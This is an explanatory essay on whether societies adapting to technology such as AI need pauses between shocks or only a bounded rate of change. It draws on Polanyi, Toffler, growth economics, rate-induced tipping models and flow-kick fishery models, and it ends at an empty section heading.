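# Does society need pauses between technological shocks, or only a bounded rate of change?

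## What would it mean to need pauses, and not just slower change?

When a new technology arrives, workers retrain, companies reorganise and legislatures work out new rules, which usually takes years. Historians, economists, ecologists and disaster researchers have each studied what makes such adjustment succeed or fail, and the question has come up again with calls to slow or pause the development of AI. Change can come too fast, but "too fast" is ambiguous. It might mean too much change per year, or it might mean change without a break, so that nobody finishes adjusting to one thing before the next arrives.

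In an invented example, new software will eliminate 12,000 clerical jobs in one region over twelve years. The region can move 1,500 people a year into new work. This is its *adaptation capacity*, the most adjustment it can make per unit of time.

Suppose a region loses 12,000 jobs in one month and then needs eight years to find everyone new work. The job loss is a *shock*, a change that arrives quickly compared with the time it takes to adapt to it. The eight years are the *recovery time*, the time a system needs to absorb one shock if no other arrives. The *adaptation lag* is the distance between current conditions and the conditions to which society has adjusted. Here it is the number of people still waiting for work, which falls from 12,000 to zero over the eight years.

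Now suppose employers cut 3,000 jobs at the start of years one, four, seven and ten. The region absorbs each cut in two years and then has a year with nobody waiting. The lag never exceeds 3,000. Each interval between cuts is a *pause*, a period in which no new change of the relevant kind arrives.

Or the region may lose the jobs at a rate of about 83 a month for twelve years. This is *steady change*, which continues at a roughly constant rate with no quiet intervals. The region can place 125 people a month, so the lag stays close to zero.

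All three schedules average 1,000 jobs a year. In total, the single shock causes 48,000 person-years of waiting, the four steps cause 12,000, and the steady stream causes almost none. On these assumptions, spreading the change out reduces waiting, but pauses don't help, since the most spread-out schedule has none.

But one different assumption reverses the ranking. Suppose the region retrains people through a two-year college course with 3,000 places, which still comes to 1,500 people a year, and every further job loss shows that the college picked the wrong trades and has to start the course over. The four-step schedule works as before, since each class graduates a year before the next cut. Under the steady stream, no class ever graduates, and after twelve years all 12,000 people are waiting. Halving the stream to 500 jobs a year leaves 6,000 people waiting, and still no one graduates. The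 slower stream does less damage, but the region adapts only if it gets two years in a row without job losses.

The college is an extreme case, and real institutions presumably lose some of their unfinished work and keep the rest. Still, the two versions of the region correspond to two general claims. The *pause view* is that adaptation succeeds only if shocks are far enough apart for recovery. The *rate view* is that adaptation succeeds whenever change has a *bounded rate*, meaning that the amount of change per unit of time stays below some ceiling, with or without pauses.

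A society that kept up with unbroken change for decades would refute the pause view. The rate view is harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that the ceiling was lower than anyone thought. Evidence against it would have to resemble the college, in that a society copes with change in bursts, fails when the same amount arrives continuously, and keeps failing as the continuous change slows. Pauses might also not be strictly necessary but still raise the pace of change a society can stand. The rate view would then be true, with a low ceiling for unbroken change, and planners would still have a good reason to schedule pauses.

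### Holding the average equal

A pause usually lowers the average rate of change too, so most real examples are hard to interpret. If employers in the steady case cut no jobs every third year and never make up those cuts later, the average falls from 1,000 jobs a year to 667. If the region then does better, nobody can tell whether the pause or the smaller total helped. Someone who thinks society needs only a limit on the rate of change would also have predicted the improvement. For a fair test, employers would have to cut 1,500 jobs in each of the two active years, so that the total over three years was still 3,000.

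The same confusion arises when someone tries to slow change. A government that halves the pace by keeping the cuts at 3,000 and spacing them six years apart also lengthens the pauses. If the policy works, that isn't evidence that the rate alone mattered.

An average rate also depends on the period over which it is measured. A limit of 1,000 jobs a year, measured over twelve years, permits the loss of all 12,000 in the first month. Measured over three years, it permits the steps of 3,000, and measured month by month, it permits only the stream. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, similarly writes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that economic growth looks smooth over thousands of years but turns into discrete improvements up close. Whether change counts as steady or as a series of shocks therefore depends on the period chosen, and the sensible choice is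 the recovery time. Changes a week apart are a steady stream to an institution that needs five years to respond, but well-spaced events to a person who needs an afternoon.

### Three meanings of "adapted"

Even if the averages are equal, two people could look at the same society and disagree about whether it had adapted, because "adapted" has at least three meanings.

"Adapted" sometimes means "back to normal". The ecologist C. S. Holling (1996) called this engineering resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. The concept assumes that a system has one resting state, and it measures how well the system resists being pushed away from that state and how quickly it returns. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Resilience Definitions* gives recovery time as the unit of measurement. If "adapted" means this, the pause view is nearly true by definition, since nothing can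 return to rest while something is still pushing it. But this is an odd standard for technology, since hardly anyone would say that society failed to adapt to the car because it never went back to horses.

"Adapted" can also mean keeping pace, like a runner who stays ten metres behind a bus. By this standard a society succeeds if its lag stays bounded, even if the change never stops. The rate view fits this meaning best, but it leaves open how large a lag people can live with. In the invented region, a constant 3,000 people out of work would count as a bounded lag, but it would still be a hardship for those people. There may also be a *threshold*, a level of damage or lag beyond which a system does not recover by itself, and a stable lag could be close to it.

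A society may also settle in a new state. Holling used the term ecological resilience for the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it flips into a different regime, controlled by different processes. Some flips are irreversible, or reverse only slowly and with deliberate help. Holling's examples are mostly losses, such as grassland that turns into scrub. In a society, though, the new state may be the purpose of the change, and *Community Resilience to Climate Change* includes the ability to adapt and transform in resilience, along with the ability to withstand a disturbance. Whether settling in this sense requires a pause is an open question, and the answer depends on whether the new arrangements can form while conditions are still changing. Answering it also requires judging whether the new state is good, which can't be determined from the speed of change.

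A country whose laws always trail its technology by two years passes the test of bounded lag but fails the test of recovery, because it has not returned to any earlier state. Whether it has settled depends on whether permanent revision counts as a settled way of life. People who report that societies do or do not need pauses have usually chosen one of these tests already, often without saying so.

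### Polanyi on the enclosures

The best-known historical argument about pace concerns enclosure in Tudor England. Landlords fenced off open fields and commons, and many turned ploughland into pasture for wool. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, but conversion to pasture destroyed houses and farm work and threatened to depopulate whole counties. The Crown tried to stop enclosure from the 1490s or earlier until the 1640s, but failed. Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws against it had been futile, and one of them took the constant repetition of the Acts as proof.

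Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, thought that these historians had misjudged what the laws were for. A law that fails to stop a trend may still delay it, and the delay may be worth having. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction," he wrote, adding that governments frequently can't control the direction but may well have some say over the rate. His mechanism is close to the arithmetic of the invented region. The woollen industry was spreading through the countryside and could employ people displaced by sheep, but it took time to grow. Whether they found work before hardship ruined them depended on the speed of enclosure relative to the growth of new jobs. In Polanyi's judgement, England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure until people could bear it.

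That "only because" is the weak point of Polanyi's argument. He conceded that the legislation never seriously obstructed the enclosures. Enclosers often had their own servants sworn onto the juries, and a lord could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. Laws that easy to dodge may not have slowed enclosure much. Polanyi didn't estimate how fast it would have gone without them, so his case rests on the mechanism being plausible. It is plausible, but how much of England's escape it explains is unknown.

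His argument is a version of the rate view. He described royal pressure that hardly let up for a century and a half, and his account doesn't depend on quiet intervals. He noted that the worst destruction happened in patches. This complicates the argument, because enclosure was a sudden shock to a village that lost its fields, even though it was a slow trend across England as a whole. The national rate presumably still mattered to the villagers because it determined how many other people were looking for the same work in the wool trade.

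In his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz extended the point to Russia after communism. He argued that rapid transformation destroys old ways of coping before new ones develop. Russia's economy shrank by almost half, and the poverty rate rose from 2 percent to nearly 50 percent. But Stiglitz also blamed the order of the reforms, which introduced markets before the laws and institutions that markets need. Russia is therefore a poor test of the effect of speed alone, because slower reforms in the same order might have failed too.

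### Toffler, and Crawford's reply

Alvin Toffler, an American writer and futurist, applied the argument to individuals. In *Future Shock* (1970), he claimed that people can absorb only a limited amount of change, and that "too much change in too short a time" leaves them disoriented and ill. He had used the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, though Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, found it in a 1963 talk by Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman. Toffler started from the sociologist William Ogburn's theory of cultural lag, in which stress comes from different parts of society changing at different speeds. He added a second lag, between how fast people's surroundings change and how fast they can respond, and said future shock came from the growth of that lag. He pointed out that a person with future shock, unlike a traveller with culture shock,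 cannot go back to familiar surroundings.

Toffler's best evidence came from medicine. The psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had given points to life events according to how much adjustment each required: 100 for the death of a spouse, 20 for moving house, 13 for a holiday. Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, then scored about 3,000 American sailors on the changes in their lives over the past year and compared the scores with medical records from six months at sea. The 10 percent of men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least.

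The score measures the total amount of change over a year, so a sailor who married, moved and changed jobs within one week gets the same score as one who did these things four months apart. The study therefore cannot distinguish the rate view from the pause view. It does not establish that the changes caused the sickness, since a man whose life was already going badly might both go through many changes and fall sick. It also measured a crew's sick days, which are quite different from a society's ability to adapt.

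Toffler did advise people to space out major changes in their lives. He suggested that a job transfer should perhaps not follow too closely on a divorce, and that a recent widow should not rush to sell her house. He also recommended "stability zones", parts of life that a person keeps constant while others change, which amounts to a pause in one area at a time. But he rejected a society-wide moratorium on change. He thought it would fail and set off larger and bloodier changes later, and that some reforms were already overdue.

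Toffler also answered an argument for changing everything at once. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had studied the people of Manus, an island north of New Guinea, who adopted a modern way of life within a generation. She concluded that people do better when they replace their whole way of life than when they take in fragments of a new one. Toffler granted that mismatched fragments cause trouble, but replied that the people of Manus had imported a finished culture that others had already tested, while industrial countries have to invent theirs as they go and face a succession of temporary ones. If he was right, changing everything at once is an option mainly for societies that modernize late.

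Crawford's writing on progress contains a reply to Toffler, which is that societies have become better at adapting, so a pace that would have broken an earlier society need not break a later one. This argument depends on how much control people have. In Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1*, the early hunter-gatherers who took up farming had almost no say in the matter. Population growth or a changing climate probably forced them into it, and they could not have recognised a change of that size while it was happening. Crawford argued in the Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* that people now have more control over their lives than ever before. He also recommends treating any argument against continued progress as a claim that some particular problem is insoluble. In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, he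 stresses that people have solved a great many problems and that the possible laws and institutions nobody has tried yet are practically unlimited.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks adaptation must eventually fail, but a weaker one to Toffler, who worried about time. Even if a solution exists, people may not find it before the next problem arrives. The college in the invented region could always design a good course, but it never had two years to teach one.

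The record since 1970 may support Crawford only weakly, because society may have had less to adapt to than in earlier decades. GZERO Media's *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all* points out that the world did not fall apart, and suggests that Toffler underestimated society's ability to adapt. But an essay from the computer scientist John McCarthy's files, also called *Future Shock* (1971), argued that technology had changed daily life much faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case to an audience. He said that his grandmother, born in 1905, saw cars, aeroplanes, radio and television arrive in her first fifty years, and that nobody in the room had lived through anything so radical. If McCarthy's essay and Cowen are right, 1890 to 1920 would be a better test of people's capacity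 to adapt than the decades since Toffler wrote.

Crawford's reply also requires the capacity to adapt to stay ahead of change, which growth alone doesn't guarantee. In the invented region, suppose job losses start at 1,000 a year and grow by 5 percent annually, while the number of people the region can place starts at 1,500 a year and grows by 3 percent. The region's capacity grows every year, but after about 21 years job losses exceed it.

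## Can adaptation keep up with change that never stops?

The invented region could place a fixed number of people in jobs each month, and it kept up because steady job losses stayed below that number. In many models of adaptation, people instead adjust faster the further behind they are, because a larger gap between old habits and new conditions gives them more to gain by changing.

In the simplest model of this kind, conditions move by r units a year and society closes a fraction k of its adaptation lag each year. The lag L then changes at the rate

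dL/dt = r − kL

New change adds to the lag, L, at a rate r, and adjustment removes a fraction k of the lag per unit of time. While the lag is small, change adds more than adjustment removes, so the lag grows. Adjustment speeds up as the lag grows, until the two balance at L = r/k. With r = 1 and k = 0.2, the lag settles at 5 units while the change continues, so no pause is needed to stop it from growing.

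If r doubles, the lag doubles to 10 units. But conditions also change by 10 units in five years, so society still lives with arrangements that suited conditions five years ago. The delay is 1/k years at any constant rate of change. Whether faster change does more harm depends on whether people suffer from the delay itself or from how much conditions change during it. For example, a five-year-old building code that is a nuisance when materials have barely changed would be dangerous if they had changed completely.

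*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on sudden climate change, adds a limit to this model. If the lag exceeds a tipping radius, R, the system stops following its conditions. Steady change is safe if the lag it produces, r/k, is less than R. If the rate varies, the system is still safe as long as the rate has never reached kR, whatever the pattern of bursts and lulls, so in this model a bounded rate is enough without pauses. A burst above kR may also be harmless, because the lag takes time to build up. Pauses don't lower the model's long-run average lag, which is the average rate divided by k. Bunching the change only makes the lag swing further above and below that average.

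### Education and the technology gap

Economists have used nearly the same equation since the 1960s to explain how new techniques spread. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguished the technology people know about from the technology they use. In their model, T is the level that practice would reach if every new technique spread instantly, and it grows at a constant proportional rate λ. A is the level of technology in practice. The symbol h stands for the education of the people who decide whether to adopt new techniques, and φ(h), which rises with h, is the speed at which they close the gap:

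dA/dt = φ(h)(T − A)

Dividing both sides by A shows that practice improves at a proportional rate of φ(h) times the relative gap, (T − A)/A. In the long run practice must improve at the same rate as knowledge, λ, so the relative gap settles at λ/φ(h). If knowledge grows by 2 percent a year and φ(h) is 0.2, the best known technology is 10 percent ahead of practice. If knowledge grows by 4 percent, the gap is 20 percent, and enough extra schooling to double φ(h) would bring it back to 10 percent. With φ(h) still at 0.2, faster growth barely changes the delay in years, which is 4.8 at 2 percent growth and 4.6 at 4 percent.

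Nelson and Phelps took their evidence for the role of education from American farming, where better educated farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They argued that these farmers could understand what the Department of Agriculture, the farm journals and the seed companies told them, and so could tell good ideas from bad ones. A farmer who got less from the journals was prudent to wait until a better educated friend had tried the new method successfully. They conceded that part of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

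In the model, this kind of education is valuable only while technology is advancing. In a stagnant economy, the gap closes by itself, however little schooling people have. When technology advances quickly, more schooling can substitute for slower change, because both reduce λ/φ(h).

In the model, though, practice improves faster as the relative gap widens, with no upper limit on the speed. This assumption guarantees that even a country with very little schooling ends up growing as fast as the frontier, although it remains far behind.

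### When capacity runs out

The economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel, in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2003), favoured a version of the model in which a country is not guaranteed to keep up with the leader. Technologies far ahead of a country's own are harder to adopt, perhaps because they don't suit its mix of labour and equipment. However far behind the country falls, copying the leader can add at most c to its annual growth, where c depends on education. It keeps up only if c + g exceeds the leader's growth rate, where g is the growth from its own innovation.

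If c is 3 percent and g is 0.5 percent, the follower's productivity settles at half the leader's when the leader grows by 2 percent a year, and at a sixth when the leader grows by 3 percent. If the leader grows by 3.5 percent or more, the follower's productivity shrinks towards zero as a share of the leader's. The follower therefore loses two-thirds of its relative productivity when the leader's growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, even though 3 percent is still below the ceiling.

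Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the model on productivity growth between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the leader. Their 2002 draft covered 84 countries and put the threshold for catching up at an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

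That is a good hit rate, but they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years and acknowledged that the count was not a formal test. Countries with little schooling in 1960 were presumably also poorer and worse governed. The comparison is also between followers with different capacities behind the same leader, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when the leader speeds up.

Long delays usually begin well before the rate of change reaches the most an institution can handle. Suppose a safety office can review 100 products a year. If companies submit 110, the backlog grows by 10 every year indefinitely. If they submit fewer than 100, the office keeps up on average, but products still pile up at times because several may arrive in one week and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queue, with one reviewer and with random arrivals and review times, the average backlog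 (including the product under review) is the load divided by one minus the load, where the load is submissions as a share of capacity. The average backlog is 4 products at 80 percent load and 19 at 95 percent. Raising submissions from 80 to 95 a year, an increase of less than a fifth, therefore quadruples the average time a product spends in the office, from 18 days to 73.

A queue can form even below full load because the reviewer cannot save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one, while unfinished work carries over. If products arrived at exact intervals and each took equally long to review, no queue would form at any load up to 100 percent. At 80 percent load, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the time, in short, unscheduled gaps that absorb the overflow from busy weeks. A low enough average rate therefore brings small pauses with it. A government that sees the office coping well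 at 80 percent could easily conclude that it would also cope at 95 percent.

### When change speeds up

If change keeps accelerating, it will eventually exceed any fixed capacity to adapt. If the region's job losses grow by 5 percent a year, as before, but its capacity stays at 1,500 people, losses exceed capacity after a little over eight years. Doubling the capacity to 3,000 delays this by another fourteen years. Likewise, if AI progress keeps accelerating, a single expansion of training schemes or regulators' budgets would only delay the problem, and capacity would have to keep growing.

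The outcome is less clear if society closes a fixed *fraction* of its lag, because adjustment then speeds up too. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) works out a mathematical case in which conditions grow exponentially and the system closes its lag at a fixed proportional rate. With the paper's illustrative growth rate, the system ends up at two-thirds of the level of its conditions. By the time conditions have risen from 1 to 148, the gap has grown from a third of a unit to about 49 units, and it keeps growing without limit but without any sudden change.

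Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's equation is the Nelson–Phelps equation with φ(h) set to 1. They described its solution as drifting away from the stable state, while Nelson and Phelps called the same behaviour an equilibrium because they measured the gap as a proportion. Both descriptions are correct. For productivity, the proportional gap seems the natural measure. For a regulator with a backlog of unexamined products, each of which could hurt someone, the absolute number matters more, and by that measure society is falling further behind.

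### The critical rate

In all these models, more change means a larger lag, but fast enough change can also push a system into a different state. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) describes systems that follow their conditions while these change slowly, but stop following them once the change exceeds a *critical rate*. This can happen even if no level of the conditions is dangerous in itself. For example, certain nerve cells tolerate a very high voltage if it builds up slowly, but fire if it rises quickly.

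The standard example, from Ashwin and colleagues, is a single equation:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, μ is a positive constant, and λ stands for outside conditions (unrelated to the λ of Nelson and Phelps). If λ is fixed, x stops moving when (x + λ)² = μ, which happens at two points. The lower one, x = −λ − √μ, is stable, so x returns to it after a small push. The upper one, x = −λ + √μ, is a threshold above which x grows without limit. Changing λ moves both points but doesn't change the distance between them, 2√μ, or how stable the lower one is.

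Now let λ rise at a steady rate r. The stable point moves down at speed r, and x has to chase it. Writing y for x + λ, which measures the position of the system relative to its moving conditions, gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

If r is less than μ, y settles at −√(μ − r), and x follows the stable point at a constant lag of √μ − √(μ − r). If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so y rises without limit from any starting position. The critical rate is therefore μ, above which the system fails even though a stable state exists at every moment.

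It fails because x can never move toward the stable point faster than μ. Its speed toward that point is μ − y², which is zero at the stable point, rises as the lag grows, peaks at μ halfway to the threshold, and then falls. A larger lag therefore speeds up adjustment only up to the halfway mark, whereas in the linear model a larger lag always does so. Similarly, a modest backlog may prompt extra effort in a government department, while a huge one may tie up the staff in emergencies.

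With μ = 1, small disturbances die away at the rate k = 2, so the linear model predicts a lag of r/2. The two models agree at low speeds and then part:

| Rate r | Lag in the linear model | Lag in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | grows without limit |

Someone who measured the recovery from small disturbances and knew that the threshold was 2 units away would calculate from the linear model that any rate up to 4 was safe, but the true limit is 1.

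Failure can also take a long time to show. If time is measured in years and r = 1.01, just above the critical rate, a system that starts at the stable point takes about 29 years to reach the threshold, even though it recovers from most of a small disturbance within half a year. Until then, an observer would think the system was coping. It would return to its stable state if the change stopped in year 25, but not if the change stopped in year 30. A pause can therefore rescue a system after change has exceeded the critical rate, as long as the pause begins before the system reaches the threshold.

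Ashwin and colleagues showed that the critical rate is lower for a system that starts more than halfway to the threshold. With μ = 1, a system that starts three-quarters of the way there can withstand a rate of only 0.75. A pause that lets it catch up restores the limit to 1, but no pause raises it further. In this example, a bounded rate is enough for a society that starts out well adjusted, but a society still adjusting to earlier changes can tolerate faster change if it pauses first.

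Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, found that change that eventually levels off has a slightly higher critical rate than change that goes on forever, and that random disturbances can push a system over the threshold even when the rate is below critical. Wieczorek and colleagues pointed out that a system can fail to keep up even when conditions change much more slowly than it recovers, if a small change in conditions moves its stable state a long way.

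Faster change is sometimes safer. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, simulated a system whose original stable state vanishes over a middle range of conditions and then reappears. The system had time to fall into the other state when conditions passed through that range slowly, but when they passed through quickly, it was still close enough to the original state to return to it. Margaret Mead's case for replacing a whole way of life at once follows similar reasoning, if the danger lies in being halfway through the change.

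### Do societies have critical rates?

Some systems have no critical rate. Kiers and Jones (2018), in *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, restated a condition that rules one out when a single quantity describes the system. The condition is that a system starting from any of its past stable states would still settle into the current one. Even an instant jump in conditions then does no lasting damage. They found that a system with two or more interacting quantities can meet this condition and still tip. Any society has far more than two, so it might still have a critical rate even if it could recover from a jump in one thing at a time.

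Evidence from human institutions is thin. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, applied the idea to Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, whose membership rose and then fell between 1963 and 2023. In the model, a group that drops below a threshold size shrinks further. The threshold can rise over time, and if it rises fast enough, it overtakes a group that was previously large enough. The model reproduced the rise and fall in membership. But a single rise and fall is fairly easy to reproduce when the threshold can vary over time, and Yoshioka offered the result as a proof of concept. The cooperatives might have declined just as much if conditions had changed slowly.

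### Detecting a critical rate in advance

Researchers usually look for approaching tipping points by watching for slower recovery. As a stable state weakens, small disturbances last longer, so measurements vary more and each one is more like the last. At best, this works for systems that approach a dangerous *level*. In the standard example, the stable state is equally strong at every λ, so studying the system at fixed conditions would reveal no weakening. Some warning is possible if the pace itself rises gradually, because recovery around the moving lag slows as r approaches μ. Ritchie and Sieber cited earlier work on a similar model in which both the variation and the similarity between successive measurements increased before the closest approach to the critical rate.

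When change is rapid, the signs are much less useful. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin tested them in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the ocean currents that carry warm water north. They added fresh water at an increasing rate for 100 years, held the rate at its peak for 300 and reduced it over 200, with random variation, then compared runs that collapsed with runs that survived. While the inflow was rising, none of their four indicators predicted collapse better than chance. The speed of recovery never became informative. Their own indicator, the distance to a threshold that moves with the conditions, became useful while the inflow was held at its peak, but to calculate it they needed the system's equations, its current state and the whole future course of the inflow.

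Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, found that the standard early warning signs rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that didn't. They built an indicator that measures how badly a fitted model that includes outside conditions predicts the system's next step. This indicator rose much more in the runs that tipped. In ten runs of a full climate model, it also picked out the two in which the circulation weakened. They warned that a rise is hard to interpret without comparison runs that don't tip.

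Warnings can fail even for the kind of tipping they were designed to detect. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), they may appear only very close to the critical level in systems with many interacting parts. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes linked systems in which researchers can foresee that the first system will tip, but not that the one it drives will. If technology disrupts employers, and this in turn disrupts public finances, watching public finances might give no warning.

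Researchers can now detect some approaching failures in simulations, where they know the equations or can run the same century many times. Nobody has the equations for a labour market or a legislature, and nobody can rerun a society's history. A government that wanted to stay below a critical rate of change would have to leave a wide margin, because it could not count on a warning as it got close.

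## When does the spacing of shocks matter?

In the linear model, the spacing of shocks affects only how far the lag swings around its average. Suppose each shock adds S units to the lag, a shock arrives every P years, and society closes its lag at the proportional rate k. In the P years after a shock, the lag shrinks to e^(−kP) of its peak. Once the pattern has settled, society removes exactly S units between one shock and the next, so

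peak lag = S/(1 − e^(−kP))

The average lag stays at S/(kP), as it would be under steady change of S/P units a year.

The table compares four schedules with k = 0.2 and an average of one unit of change a year. The last two columns show average harm, with steady change set at 100. Harm is assumed to rise with the square of the lag in one column and with its square root in the other.

| Schedule | Lowest lag | Highest lag | Average lag | Harm (square) | Harm (square root) |
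|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 units every 5 years | 2.9 | 7.9 | 5 | 108 | 99 |
| 10 units every 10 years | 1.6 | 11.6 | 5 | 131 | 96 |
| 20 units every 20 years | 0.4 | 20.4 | 5 | 207 | 87 |

Harm rises faster than the lag when people can cope with a small lag but not a large one. A family might live on its savings for three months without wages but lose its home after nine. In that case, the same total change does the most harm when it comes in large, rare shocks, because the added harm in the years after each shock outweighs the harm avoided in the calmer years before the next.

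Harm rises more slowly than the lag when most of the damage comes with the first disruption. Once a water company has closed a street, a gas company digging there in the same month adds little disruption, so a city does better to bunch the roadworks and then leave the street alone. Caribbean coral reefs seem to follow this pattern. According to Live Science's *Caribbean Hurricanes Cluster, Letting Coral Reefs Mend*, the first hurricane in a cluster removes the fragile corals, and the long quiet period after the cluster lets the reef recover. Peter Mumby, who co-wrote the underlying study, said in the University of Exeter's *Hurricane images* that hurricanes at a given long-term rate do less damage when they are clustered.

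### A fishery that collapses at a sustainable rate

Spacing matters much more if there is a threshold, because a single swing past it is enough. Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, studied this with a model in which a system recovers undisturbed for a fixed time (the flow), suffers a sudden loss (the kick), and then repeats the cycle. Their main example is an imaginary fishery. When nobody fishes, a stock of x kilotonnes (kt) changes at the yearly rate

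dx/dt = x(1 − x/100)(x/20 − 1)

The stock levels off at 100 kt and dies out if it falls below 20 kt. It grows fastest at about 70 kt, where it adds 52.5 kt a year.

If boats take 12 kt every three months, or 48 kt a year, the stock settles into a cycle between 73 kt after each harvest and 85 kt before the next. If they take the same annual amount in harvests of 40 kt every ten months, the stock collapses, even though the pauses are more than three times as long.

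Small harvests keep the stock close to the size at which it grows fastest. A harvest of 40 kt reduces it to a size where it grows more slowly, and growth slows again as the stock recovers towards 100 kt. By the equation above, the stock needs at least 10.4 months to regrow 40 kt, whatever its starting size, so harvesting that much every ten months leaves it a little smaller each time.

Every size of harvest has a shortest interval that the stock can survive. On a graph of harvest size against interval, these points form a curve that Meyer and colleagues named the *resilience boundary*. Their equation gives the following points on it:

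| Size of each harvest | Shortest safe interval | Largest safe catch per year |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous fishing | none | 52.5 kt |
| 12 kt | 2.8 months | 52 kt |
| 20 kt | 4.7 months | 51 kt |
| 40 kt | 10.4 months | 46 kt |
| 60 kt | 19.9 months | 36 kt |
| 70 kt | 29.9 months | 28 kt |
| 80 kt or more | no interval is long enough | – |

The fishery has a limit on its yearly catch, as the rate view requires, but the limit depends on how the harvests are spaced. Harvests of up to 20 kt barely lower the limit, while harvests of 70 kt cut it almost in half. A single harvest above 80 kt takes even a full stock below the threshold.

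As the harvests get smaller and more frequent, the model turns into one of continuous fishing. Suppose boats take rτ kt every τ years, where τ is very short. If f(x) is the natural growth rate, the stock grows by about τf(x) between harvests, so its net growth per year approaches f(x) − r as τ shrinks. Continuous fishing is safe as long as r stays below the fishery's critical rate, which is the peak of f(x), 52.5 kt a year.

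Even a system with no threshold of its own can fail in this way. *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models* (Meyer, Fusco and colleagues, 2023) models a population that recovers from any level above zero. Its growth rate is x(1 − x), where x is its size as a share of the maximum. The population can sustain a continuous harvest at a rate of 0.24, or a harvest of 0.096 every 0.4 time units. A harvest of 0.6 every 2.5 time units has the same average rate but destroys the population.

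For this population, a formula from the 2018 paper gives the largest sustainable harvest as tanh(τ/4), where τ is the time between harvests. This limit is close to τ/4 when τ is small and levels off at 1 when τ is large. At an average rate of 0.24, harvests stay within the limit only if they are less than about 1.4 time units apart. The 2023 paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, a continuous model predicts the right stable states if shocks are small and frequent enough. Anyone who replaces large, occasional shocks with their yearly average could miss a collapse.

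### Less room for other shocks

Regular harvests also reduce the stock's protection against other shocks. An unfished stock of 100 kt survives any single loss of less than 80 kt. Under the quarterly harvest, a stock that starts below 54 kt can't regrow 12 kt before the next harvest, so it shrinks every quarter until it collapses. Meyer and colleagues calculated that an extra loss of 35 kt would make the stock collapse, even if it left the stock well above 20 kt. Just after a harvest, when the stock is at 73 kt, a loss of 20 kt would be enough.

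Continuous fishing at 48 kt a year offers hardly more protection, because the stock then settles at 80 kt and collapses if it drops below 60 kt. Most of the lost margin is therefore due to the size of the annual catch, and spreading the catch more evenly doesn't restore it. Similarly, a society that seems to be coping with a regular series of technological shocks may have little capacity left for a war or an epidemic.

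Its past record might not reveal this either. Meyer and colleagues compared their fishery with another that has the same maximum stock and the same threshold, and recovers equally fast from small losses. The other stock grows more slowly at intermediate sizes, adding at most about 37 kt a year, so a catch of 48 kt a year ruins it on any schedule. Nobody could tell the two stocks apart from their recovery after small losses, or from the largest single loss that each could survive.

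Real shocks vary in size and timing. Meyer and colleagues proved that any system described by one quantity is safe if it could withstand the largest possible shock repeated at the shortest possible interval. It fails if it could not withstand even the smallest shock repeated at the longest interval. If the system could survive some combinations of shock size and interval but not others, their method cannot determine whether it is safe.

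Longer pauses can also do harm when two quantities interact. Meyer and colleagues added identical pulses of meltwater to a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which tracks temperature and salinity. The model stayed in its present regime when the pulses were 0.1 time units apart, but moved into the other regime when they were one time unit apart. After a pulse, temperature and salinity drift further from their resting values before they return, and the longer interval gave them time to drift before the next pulse. This can't happen in a model with a single quantity, such as the fishery model, but a society has many quantities that can change.

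The fishery also loses a fixed tonnage at each harvest, however few fish remain. Many shocks instead take a share of what is there, as when a recession closes one company in ten. Courcelle, MacDonald and Patel (2026), in *Persistence of n-Species Lotka–Volterra Models with Periodic Pulses*, derived a general condition under which populations survive regular losses of this kind. For a single species without a threshold, it reduces to

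rτ + ln(1 + h) > 0

Here r is the growth rate of a small population, τ is the interval between losses, and h is the proportional change at each loss, so h = −0.5 if the population halves. A population that loses half its members every year survives if r is above 0.69 per year, and so does one that loses three-quarters every two years. Spacing has no effect on survival as long as the losses compound to the same total over the same period. With several species, each loss also changes how they compete afterwards, so spacing can matter.

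### When every interruption means starting over

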